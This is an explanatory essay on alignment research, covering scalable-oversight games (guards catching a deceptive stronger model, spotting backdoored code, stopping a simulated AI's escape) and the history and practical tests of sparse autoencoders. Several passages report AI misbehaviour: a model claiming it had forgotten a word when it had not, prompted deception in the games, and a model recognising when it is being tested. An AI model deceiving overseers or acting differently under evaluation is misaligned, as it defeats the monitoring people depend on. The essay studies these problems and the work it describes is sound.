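Suppose the final system is 400 points more capable than the first guard, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game in both roles. If the game favours neither role, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them creates two steps that each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game favours the guard enough to make the original contest even, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps then each succeed 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. In this example, intermediate models help only when the game favours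 the guard.

With the measured slopes and the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success at a 400-point gap:

| Game | Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | find the one hidden killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | notice a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

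Debate looks much safer than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

These percentages are not forecasts for real systems. The models were deceptive only because they were prompted to be, the games are simple, and the calculation treats the links in a chain as independent. But the curves can show an investor how quickly supervision deteriorates when the stronger system is working against it, which PGR can't.

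### What a curve has to measure

The effect appeared in other models on language tasks, as expected from the 2023 curves. It is still unknown whether weak-to-strong training is useful, either for present models or for much more capable ones. The production attempt at Anthropic found no benefit, but it was too limited to settle this even for present models.

That attempt used people's preferences between chatbot answers, the kind of data on which plain training had done worst in 2023. Extrapolating from the language tasks would have suggested a large benefit, but the reward-modelling results would have suggested little. The reward-modelling curve deserved more weight, however smooth the other two were, because it was the only one that measured something OpenAI needed for a product.

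A curve used to justify a large team should show how many serious mistakes the supervisor misses as the supervised system becomes more capable. The share of the performance gap recovered is not enough, because the student in the earlier example recovers 75% of the gap and still gets a quarter of the answers wrong. The same plot should include the simplest alternative, such as putting five examples in a prompt. If the concern is that a system might mislead people on purpose, the experiment also needs a model that is trying to mislead them.

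It would help even more to predict new results with the curve. Burns and colleagues list it as an open question whether anyone can reliably extrapolate these results across many orders of magnitude. Researchers could investigate that now by fitting a curve to small students, publishing a forecast for a much larger one, and only then training it. Gao and colleagues did something similar when they extended their reward-model curve from 1,000 samples to 60,000. A series of accurate forecasts would make it more reasonable to trust the next one, including the first that nobody can check against correct labels.

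## Sparse autoencoders: from toy models to frontier models

Debate and weak-to-strong training both rely on evaluating what a model writes. Interpretability researchers want to examine the computation that produces the text, so that people could notice a model lying even when its answer looks right. Between 2022 and 2024, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became one of the field's largest bets on how to do this. The first evidence came from toy networks, and within two years researchers had evidence from commercial models.

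### Five features in two dimensions

Studying a network one neuron at a time is hard because, although each neuron is a single number that rises and falls with the input, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone who sees only that this neuron is active knows little about what the model is reading.

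One explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts, which researchers call features, than it has dimensions (separate numbers) to store them in. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, with some overlap between directions.

Suppose a network has only one number, $h$, to store two features. The features are how strongly a text concerns cats, $x_1$, and how strongly it concerns tax law, $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. The network stores $h = x_1 - x_2$, then estimates $x_1$ as $h$ and $x_2$ as $-h$, replacing any negative estimate with zero. If $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0$, then $h = 0.8$ and both estimates are correct. If both features are 0.8, then $h = 0$ and the network detects neither.

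This matters more when the features often occur together. If each appears independently in half of all texts, they clash in a third of the texts that contain either one, compared with 1 in 39 if each appears in 5% of texts.

At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn this trick on their own. They generated artificial features, squeezed them through a narrow layer and trained a network to restore them:

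$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Here $x$ lists the features, each column of $W$ is the network's direction for one feature, $b$ is a set of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduced the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on the features the researchers marked as important.

In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features. When the features were active most of the time, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon. A network without the ReLU step never stored more features than it had dimensions.

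The pentagon works because the network can filter out most of the overlap. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If each has length 1 and a single feature is fully active, the readings are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings. An offset of −0.31 removes the neighbours' false readings but also lowers the true one to 0.69. When several features are active together, the errors add up, so the arrangement is useful only for features that are usually absent.

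### What the toy model assumed

Elhage and colleagues built three assumptions about real models into their data: features are rarely active, there are many more of them than neurons, and some matter more than others. All three are plausible for language. Most words in a large body of text have nothing to do with Martin Luther King, for example, but a model still benefits from knowing who he was.

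The setup also assumed that a model's knowledge divides into separate features and that each one is a direction. This was true of the toy networks because the researchers had supplied the features. They have no list of features for a real language model, so they cannot check their results against one.

The researchers expected superposition to carry over to real models but were much less sure that the pentagons would. Their best check was to compare the toy model with what people had observed in larger networks. For example, the toy model implies that rarer features share neurons more. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the proportion of neurons with mixed meanings does rise in later layers, where features are probably rarer. But the researchers already knew about such patterns, so matching them was weaker evidence than a successful new prediction would have been. Outside researchers at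 Redwood Research and DeepMind reproduced the basic experiments, which made the toy results more trustworthy but didn't test whether they applied to other models.

The argument for the work was about safety. If people could list every feature in a model, they might be able to show that it would never deliberately deceive anyone, even in situations they hadn't thought to test. Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to make such a list possible: train models without superposition, find the features in a finished model, or combine the two. They warned that the second approach would be a massive engineering problem for large language models.

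Anthropic tried all three. The first failed for a reason absent from the toy model, which Bricken and colleagues illustrate with a single neuron that can only be on or off. Suppose that four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each have a different correct next word. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts the next word perfectly for A and has to guess among three words otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it turns on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favors the neuron with mixed meanings, even without superposition.

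### How an SAE works

That left the search for features in finished models. An SAE, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few features, has two parts.

The encoder takes the activations $x$ and computes a score for each feature in a large dictionary, which usually contains many more features than $x$ has numbers. ReLU sets most of the scores to zero:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

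The decoder stores a direction $d_i$ for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's score and adds up the results, plus a constant $c$, to rebuild the activations:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts both parts to reduce a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature and is scaled by $\lambda$. Without the penalty, an SAE with such a large dictionary could copy the activations almost perfectly using meaningless features. The penalty favors using a few features that each account for a lot. It includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by pairing tiny scores with very long directions.

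The SAE learns its features without labels. After training, a person or another model reads the texts on which a feature scores highest and proposes a label, such as "Arabic script".

The penalty also makes scores too low. Suppose that $\lambda = 1$, directions have length 1, and the activations consist of a single feature with strength 2. An accurate score of 2 has no reconstruction error and a penalty of 2, for a total of 2. A score of 1.5 has an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 1.5, for a total of 1.75, so training favors the less accurate score. With these settings, the best score is 0.5 below the feature's true strength, and any feature weaker than 0.5 gets a score of zero.

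### A test with known answers

In December 2022, three months after the toy model, a small team outside Anthropic published an interim report on whether SAEs could recover features. They generated artificial activations from 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, mixing about five directions at a time. To their slight surprise, the SAE found nearly all of the original directions. This held across a roughly tenfold range of penalties and for dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary.

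This was good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold. One reader suggested also trying data that clearly contained few features, such as random points in a square, to see whether the SAE would produce features that weren't there. That would have been a useful test, because an SAE produces a dictionary whatever data it is trained on.

The team then tried a language model with 31 million parameters. Without a list of true features, they relied on indirect signs. For example, if two SAEs of different sizes both find the true features, their dictionaries should largely agree. On the artificial data, agreement peaked when the smaller dictionary was the right size. On the language model, average similarity never rose above about 0.4, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. The team reported that they couldn't tell whether they had found the right features. They also worried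 that extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training those models.

### One rater and 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They tried dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

One of its features responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the text on which the feature was active and 98% of the text on which it was most active. None of the model's neurons behaved similarly. When the researchers forced the feature to a high value, the model began to write in Arabic script. They also retrained the model from a different random start, and an SAE trained on the new version learned a very similar feature.

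They had picked this example because it was easy to measure, so they also sampled features more broadly. One of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which. He considered both strong and weak activations, because many neurons seem to have one meaning until someone looks at their weaker activations. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Anything above 8 meant a feature was quite easy to interpret, and a zero meant he couldn't even guess what a neuron represented. Automated ratings by Claude also favoured the features.

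Saliency maps had looked just as convincing on an untrained network as on a trained one, and the researchers ran a similar control for SAEs. They randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the resulting features responded to a single word or piece of a word, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest. The original features therefore reflected something the model had learned.

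These tests support the claim that features are easier to interpret than neurons. That is a low bar, given the median neuron's score, and clearing it isn't a practical task. The researchers hadn't found a single number they trusted to measure whether an SAE was working. As a partial measure, they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and the model kept 79% of the layer's benefit to its predictions. The largest SAE kept 94.5%, but the researchers warned that such percentages could mislead, because each further gain may require many more features.

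The researchers took no position on whether a model is made of features or whether features are just a convenient description. Their results make this hard to settle, because larger dictionaries split the same concept into more features. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The next had three, one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits and one for data that encoded ordinary text. Larger dictionaries had even more. The researchers conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would find the model's true features, but an SAE might instead keep dividing concepts indefinitely.

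### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) recall in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the main worry in 2023 was whether SAEs would work on large models at all, and that after this result, scaling them became a major priority for Anthropic's interpretability team. Eight months later the team had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model customers were using at the time.

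The researchers used scaling laws to plan the work. They trained many SAEs with different numbers of features and training steps, and found that the lowest loss they could reach fell roughly as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by about the same percentage. They also used the curves to decide how to divide a given compute budget between more features and longer training.

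This made it easier to plan a large project, but the curve measured the SAE's own training loss, a proxy metric. Templeton and colleagues found that SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but they had little confidence that it was the best quantity to optimise. Nobody could infer from a smooth loss curve how much safer a better SAE would make a model.

The three final SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Dead features, which never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), made up 2% of the smallest SAE's features, 35% of the middle one's and 65% of the largest one's. The largest SAE therefore had about 12 million working features and the middle one about 2.7 million, so it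 had only about four times as many working features despite being eight times the size.

The features were much more impressive than one for Arabic script. One responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Another responded to errors in computer code, including a misspelt variable name and a division by zero, but not to a similar spelling mistake in ordinary English. When the researchers forced this feature to a high value, the model produced a false error message for correct code, and when they forced it to a strongly negative value, the model ignored a real mistake.

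The researchers also found features related to deception, flattery and biological weapons. Amplifying a feature for scam emails made the model write one, which it would normally refuse to do. In another experiment, they asked the model to forget a word. It can't do this, but it claimed that it had. After they amplified a feature for internal conflict, it admitted that it still remembered the word.

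Templeton and colleagues cautioned against reading much into these discoveries. A model trained on many stories about betrayal will naturally represent betrayal, which is different from planning to betray someone. They also had trouble measuring how often a feature responds when its concept is present. This is a serious problem for monitoring, because a feature that is active only during deception could still miss half the lies.

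The researchers made one comparison with a rival method, the linear probe. For several concepts, they built a simple probe from the same few examples they had used to find a feature, by subtracting the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. They couldn't interpret the probes' directions, and in most cases couldn't use them to change the model's behaviour as intended. This favours SAEs when examples are very scarce. But someone who cares about a particular danger can usually collect more, and the researchers said they did not yet know whether the advantage would matter in practice.

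### A bridge for a day, and two more laboratories

Days after the paper came out, Anthropic gave the public about 24 hours of access to Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model with the bridge feature forced to a high value. It mentioned the bridge in answers on almost any subject. This qualitative demonstration made the causal claim easy to grasp, because anyone could see that changing one feature changed what the model talked about. But it gave no reason to prefer SAEs to simpler methods, since an instruction to keep mentioning the bridge would have produced much the same conversation.

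OpenAI followed in June 2024 with its own scaling laws and an SAE of 16 million features for GPT-4. Its researchers replaced the sparsity penalty, which shrinks the scores as in the earlier example, with a rule that keeps a fixed number of the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The reconstructions were still far from complete. When they replaced GPT-4's own activations, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

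Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also committed to scaling SAEs to larger models. In a progress update that preceded Gemma Scope, the team named this as one of its two main goals, along with basic research on SAEs. The team had tried SAEs on one of the toy networks from 2022 and found it too simple to be an interesting substitute for a language model. It had also tried to build better steering vectors from SAE features, which worked in some cases but not others. Gemma Scope followed that summer and gave outside researchers SAEs they could test without paying to train them.

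| Date | Source of the activations | Largest dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | language model with 31 million parameters | about 100,000 features |
| October 2023 | one-layer language model with 512 neurons | 131,072 |
| May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | about 34 million |
| June 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million |

The dictionaries grew more than a hundredfold in under two years. At each step, the published results showed that the method still produced interpretable features on a larger model. This was uncertain in 2022, and the toy model deserves some credit for leading researchers to the method. But none of the results had established that the features were the units the model itself computes with, or that SAEs beat the best simple method at any practical task.

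### Ten predictions

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, had asked for that kind of evidence. In early May 2024, before Anthropic published its results on Claude 3 Sonnet, he listed ten things the company's next SAE paper might do and gave each a probability. He was most confident that it would show features that looked meaningful and use them to change the model's behaviour. He gave much lower odds to more practical achievements, such as using an SAE to fine-tune a model better than established methods.

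After the paper came out, he gave it $1-p$ points for each thing it had done and $-p$ for each thing it had not, where $p$ was the probability he had assigned to that thing. The total was −0.74. By his count, the paper had done the three things he thought most likely and none of the other seven. He admired the experiments but concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations.

The score alone is weak evidence that the results were disappointing. Casper's rule amounts to counting the achievements and subtracting the sum of the probabilities, so he had expected 3.74 achievements and got three. One more would have made the score positive. Which items were missing is more informative, because most of the seven would have shown that SAEs were useful for something. Casper had thought each of them unlikely, so their absence shouldn't have lowered anyone's opinion of SAEs very much. But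 the case for spending more still rested on interpretable features and falling loss. When researchers later compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, the simpler methods often did better, although SAEs had some use in audits.

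## Sparse autoencoders: reconstruction loss and practical tests

During 2024 researchers published one new SAE design after another and judged most of them by two numbers. L0 is the average number of features active at once, so a lower L0 leaves a person fewer features to read. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when researchers swap its activations for the SAE's reconstruction:

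$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when zeros replace them. If these are 3.0, 3.1 and 5.0, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss. The percentage depends heavily on how much the zeros raise the loss. If they had raised it to 13.0, the same reconstruction would have scored 99%.

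A stronger sparsity penalty lowers L0 but makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers therefore trained several SAEs of each design with different penalties and plotted loss recovered against L0. The resulting curve, or frontier, shows the best accuracy a design achieves at each level of sparsity. A new design counted as progress if its frontier was higher.

### A better frontier

One clear improvement was the Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. It addresses the sparsity penalty's tendency to make scores too low, as in the earlier example, where a feature with a true strength of 2 got a score of 1.5.

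A Gated SAE computes two numbers for each feature. One, $g_i$, decides whether the feature is active, and the other, $m_i$, estimates its strength:

$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} \text{ReLU}(m_i(x)) & \text{if } g_i(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The penalty applies only to $g_i$. In the example, training still lowers $g_i$ from 2 to 1.5, but the feature stays on because 1.5 is above zero. The penalty doesn't lower $m_i$, so the score can be the correct 2. A feature weaker than 0.5 still gets a score of zero.

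Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the design on three language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Gated SAEs take up to 50% more compute to train, so the researchers gave the ordinary SAEs 50% larger dictionaries. The Gated SAEs still needed only about half as many active features to rebuild the activations equally well.

It was less clear that the Gated SAEs' features were easier to understand. Raters scored 342 features as 0 (uninterpretable), 1 (maybe) or 2 (interpretable), mostly without knowing which design each came from. Gated SAEs scored 0.13 points higher on average, a gap small enough to be chance. The researchers warned that an SAE could do well on L0 and loss recovered and still not be useful for interpretability.

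A perfect reconstruction with few active features would be easy to interpret, since it would mean the features captured everything in the activations. Google DeepMind considers such a result highly unrealistic. It says it did not know what a lower but non-zero error meant, or how low the error had to be for SAEs to do any particular job. The error contains more than noise, because larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones leave out.

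Average error is also a poor measure of how well an SAE captures rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in one text in 10,000 and accounts for 1% of the activations' squared size in those texts. Dropping it completely would raise the SAE's average error by only about a millionth of the activations' average squared size. These numbers are invented, but many concepts that matter for safety, such as deliberate deception, are probably rare.

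### Harmful requests in disguise

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs helped with a practical task. They reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible. The team looked for a task that other people cared about, had an objective measure, and seemed to suit SAEs.

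They chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Some harmful requests used jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained harmful text but asked, for example, only how many words it had.

| | Training | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of prompts | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only seem toxic, and internal chat data |
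| Jailbreaks | three role-playing prompts and a string of text found by automated search | two other jailbreak prompts |
| Harmless rewordings | count the words, or ignore one numbered instruction | repeat in capitals, or list synonyms |
| Number of prompts | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The baseline was a dense linear probe, a simple classifier that can use all of the model's activations. The SAE probes could use only one or a few features. The team expected this restriction to help on unfamiliar prompts, because a dense probe might pick up accidental patterns in the training data, while a probe with a few meaningful features would have to rely on concepts such as danger or violence.

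The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. This measure is called AUC, and guessing gives 0.5. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Single-feature probes did much worse and could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, SAE probes fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

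The team suspected that training the SAEs on general text rather than the model's own conversations had hurt their performance. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on conversations worked about as well as fine-tuning.

In another experiment, the researchers tested what the reconstruction error contained by training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. Compared with a probe trained on the original activations, its AUC was less than 0.001 lower on the training prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts, or 0.039 lower after fine-tuning. The reconstruction had therefore lost information that the probe needed to classify unfamiliar prompts.

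One reader thought it was unfair to compare SAEs with linear probes. A linear probe learns from labelled examples of the exact concept people want to detect, while an SAE learns whatever features help it reconstruct the activations. The model may have its own concept that overlaps with harmful intent without matching it. An SAE that found this concept would score worse than the probe, even though it had described the model correctly. The reader suggested testing how well SAEs predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse.

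The objection is a good reason not to treat the result as proof that SAEs find the wrong features. Smith and colleagues also became less sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe at this task. But the result matters to anyone who wants a monitor for harmful requests, because the linear probe is simpler, needs less compute, and worked almost perfectly. Anthropic later used a linear probe as the first stage of its jailbreak filter.

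### 113 datasets and a quiver of arrows

A single task could have been a bad choice for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with other classifiers on 113 datasets. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, judging grammar and telling whether an athlete plays basketball. The researchers ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and repeated the core ones on a Llama model.

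Each SAE probe was a classifier trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples. The baselines were five standard methods that used the activations directly.

The researchers imagined a practitioner with a set of methods who picks the one that does best on validation data, and only then sees its score on the test. If SAE probes are useful, adding them to the set should raise that score. This procedure avoids trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test, which would have favoured SAEs by luck alone.

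With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, so they tried four:

- **Scarce data.** They used between 2 and 1,024 training examples, and adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement.
- **Unbalanced classes.** They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, with the same result.
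- **Wrong labels.** They flipped up to half the training labels. Validation labels were now unreliable too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, and the SAE probe did no better on average.
- **Changed inputs.** On eight datasets they altered the test prompts, for example by translating them. Logistic regression generally held up better.

In one of the translated tasks, a single SAE feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it was hardly active on the phrase in other languages. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active in several languages, but one striking example doesn't show how most features behave.

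Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a biology task. Their probes used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. When they also gave the baselines a better way to use the whole prompt, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. A team that stopped after the first comparison could have reported a large improvement that came mostly from a weak baseline.

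The study also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including Gated SAEs. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant, so more than a year of design work had brought no clear benefit on these tasks.

Kantamneni and colleagues say probing is also a proxy, though a better one than reconstruction error. They describe their study as one data point rather than a wholesale critique of SAEs.

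### Forgetting and steering

SAEs might still be better at changing a model than at classifying text. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. Setting a relevant feature to zero didn't work, but forcing it to a negative value did. Doing this to a single feature left the model unable to answer some of the test questions, with few side effects outside biology. Removing several topics required changing several features at once, which caused side effects at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method.

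Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran a broader comparison on two Gemma 2 models. They took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features for each of four places in the models, then used different methods to make the model work each concept into its answers. Another language model gave every answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that mentions the bridge in perfect English but ignores the question scores 0, while one with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5.

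Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive, and they also did worse than difference-in-means, the simple subtraction that Templeton and colleagues had used to build their probes. Difference-in-means also beat SAEs at detecting concepts.

The labels on SAE features may have been part of the problem. Language models write most of them, and some are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but had a label about the names of researchers. Using that feature to make a model write about researchers would probably have failed.

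Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled features using users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. With these changes, SAEs came close to the fine-tuning baseline on AxBench but still did worse than prompting. This suggests that the earlier test underestimated SAEs. But the new method kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, which favours concepts the SAE represents well. It also needs labelled examples, and not needing them was an important attraction of SAEs.

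### Why Google DeepMind withdrew

Smith and colleagues found their probing results disheartening, but they would not have changed direction without other teams' reports of similar problems with probing, unlearning and steering. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive AI, had also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. Most of the clear wins for SAEs involved narrow or artificial tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text).

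The team argued that no single failure would have meant much, because nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs, but that convincing cases where SAEs beat the baselines should have been easier to find if SAEs were a large advance. The team also knew of flaws that were hard to fix, such as features that often stay inactive when their concept is present. It gave basic SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. It kept using SAEs as a tool and said it might return to the research if someone made progress on the main flaws.

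In a later retrospective, Google DeepMind says it made significant tactical errors by spending much of 2024 measuring sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by reconstruction and sparsity. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had shown that nothing broke when SAEs were applied to frontier models, and some designs had improved the metrics, but it had learned little about whether SAEs could provide an interpretable description of any activation. It learned far more from practical tasks, and doubts it could have decided to withdraw with any confidence without them.

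In an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, they used both SAE features related to evaluations and directions made from contrasting prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real. Both approaches made the model mention being tested less often.

Google DeepMind reports that the best method for steering against one abstract concept was a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. In 2024 it would have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer against such concepts. The comparison is especially informative because the researchers needed the answer for a real audit, and the best method required almost no data.

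The vector might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal, although Google DeepMind considers this unlikely. SAEs helped the researchers understand the problem. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes features that became active when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. Anthropic concluded from its investigation that the model's internal recognition of tests had become stronger during training.

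Better reconstruction was a misleading sign of how useful SAEs would be on known concepts. In probing, unlearning and steering, simple methods usually did at least as well. One exception is a study cited by Google DeepMind, in which SAEs made better classifiers for personal information, although they still lost on English-only data. The improvements in reconstruction were real, but they were measured only against other SAEs, so they could not show that SAEs were worth using over simple methods.

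### An audit of the tests

Researchers had already begun to replace reconstruction error with tests closer to practical use, but some of those tests were unreliable.

One popular test is an automated interpretability score. A language model describes a feature, then a second model uses the description to predict where the feature will be active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for both kinds of network. A feature that responds to one common word is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing. That may be why the scores don't reflect a difference that Bricken and colleagues noticed when they read the features of a network with shuffled weights.

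*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with baselines that had random features. According to Chanin's summary in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the random baselines matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, probing with a few features, and editing a model's behaviour. Either these tests are too easy or training adds less than people thought, and the match alone doesn't show which.

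Chanin's study audits SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for comparing SAEs. He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. On one version of the targeted probe perturbation test, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for someone to tell them apart reliably from a single run of each. The test adapted from the 113 datasets was much steadier, with an average score of about 0.80 and a required difference of 0.008.

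He then tested SAEs repeatedly during training. The tests included targeted probe perturbation and a test of removing misleading correlations, which adapts SHIFT, the technique for removing gender from a classifier of professions. In at least some versions of these two tests, scores fell as training went on, which taken literally means that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

The remaining check used artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, so Chanin could calculate how well each SAE had recovered them. On the correlation test, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE he had built by giving it the correct answers. Probing with a few features tracked true quality reasonably well. Like the toy models, this check assumes that activations are sums of a few features, so a test that passes could still fail on a real language model.

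The tests were weakest at comparing SAEs that differ only slightly, which is the comparison developers usually make. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random starts. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other metrics, a different variant scored best for each random start. A researcher who trained each variant only once could easily publish an improvement that was due to chance.

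Reconstruction error was the most precise measure, which helps explain why people kept optimising it. But it didn't show whether SAEs were useful.

The 2025 results still count against SAEs despite the audit. The audit mostly concerns comparisons between SAEs, while Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAEs with other methods, and the test based on their datasets was the most reliable in the collection. The audit does suggest that if each new design improves SAEs a little, current tests may miss the improvement, and developers may build on the wrong design. Chanin's comparisons of SAEs during training all used one small language model, so the details could differ in other models.

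### Finding what nobody had labelled

Linear probes and steering vectors require researchers to know what to look for. SAEs produce a list of features without anyone specifying them in advance, so their defenders argue that people should judge SAEs by what they help researchers discover.

In their own failed test, Smith and colleagues checked which SAE features best separated harmful from harmless prompts and found one that seemed to respond to question marks. All the questions in their training data were harmless and all the harmful prompts were instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. They removed such differences before the final comparison. This also helped the linear probes, which beat the SAEs, but the team aren't sure they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone.

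Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in established datasets. One autoencoder feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known dataset labelled as grammatical. Three language models, voting on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, disagreed with about 25% of its labels. Another feature showed that AI-written texts in a different dataset more often ended in a full stop. The researchers later found both flaws using logistic regression as well.

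Google DeepMind cites research on made-up answers, in which researchers came across features that were active when the model recognised a name and knew facts about it. They could change these features to make the model invent facts about unfamiliar names or claim not to know about familiar ones. They had not been looking for such a mechanism, so they would have been unlikely to start with a labelled dataset for it. SAEs also helped in an audit for a hidden objective.

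Commenting on the post by Smith and colleagues, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks compares SAEs to clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels. He says clustering can give a useful first impression, but its groups often have odd boundaries, and once someone has a hypothesis, a method trained on labelled data will probably work better. He thinks people who hoped SAEs would lead to a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts are right to be disappointed. He had expected only partial understanding, which he thought could be useful.

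Marks also disagrees that discovery is the main benefit, attributing only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems nobody anticipated. He puts more weight on cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a model might tell people what it believes, or what it thinks they believe. If the two agree in every example people can label, a probe trained on those labels can't learn the difference. Another commenter doubted that this would happen often if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. The 2025 tests provide little evidence on this question, because the researchers had labels for the concepts they wanted.

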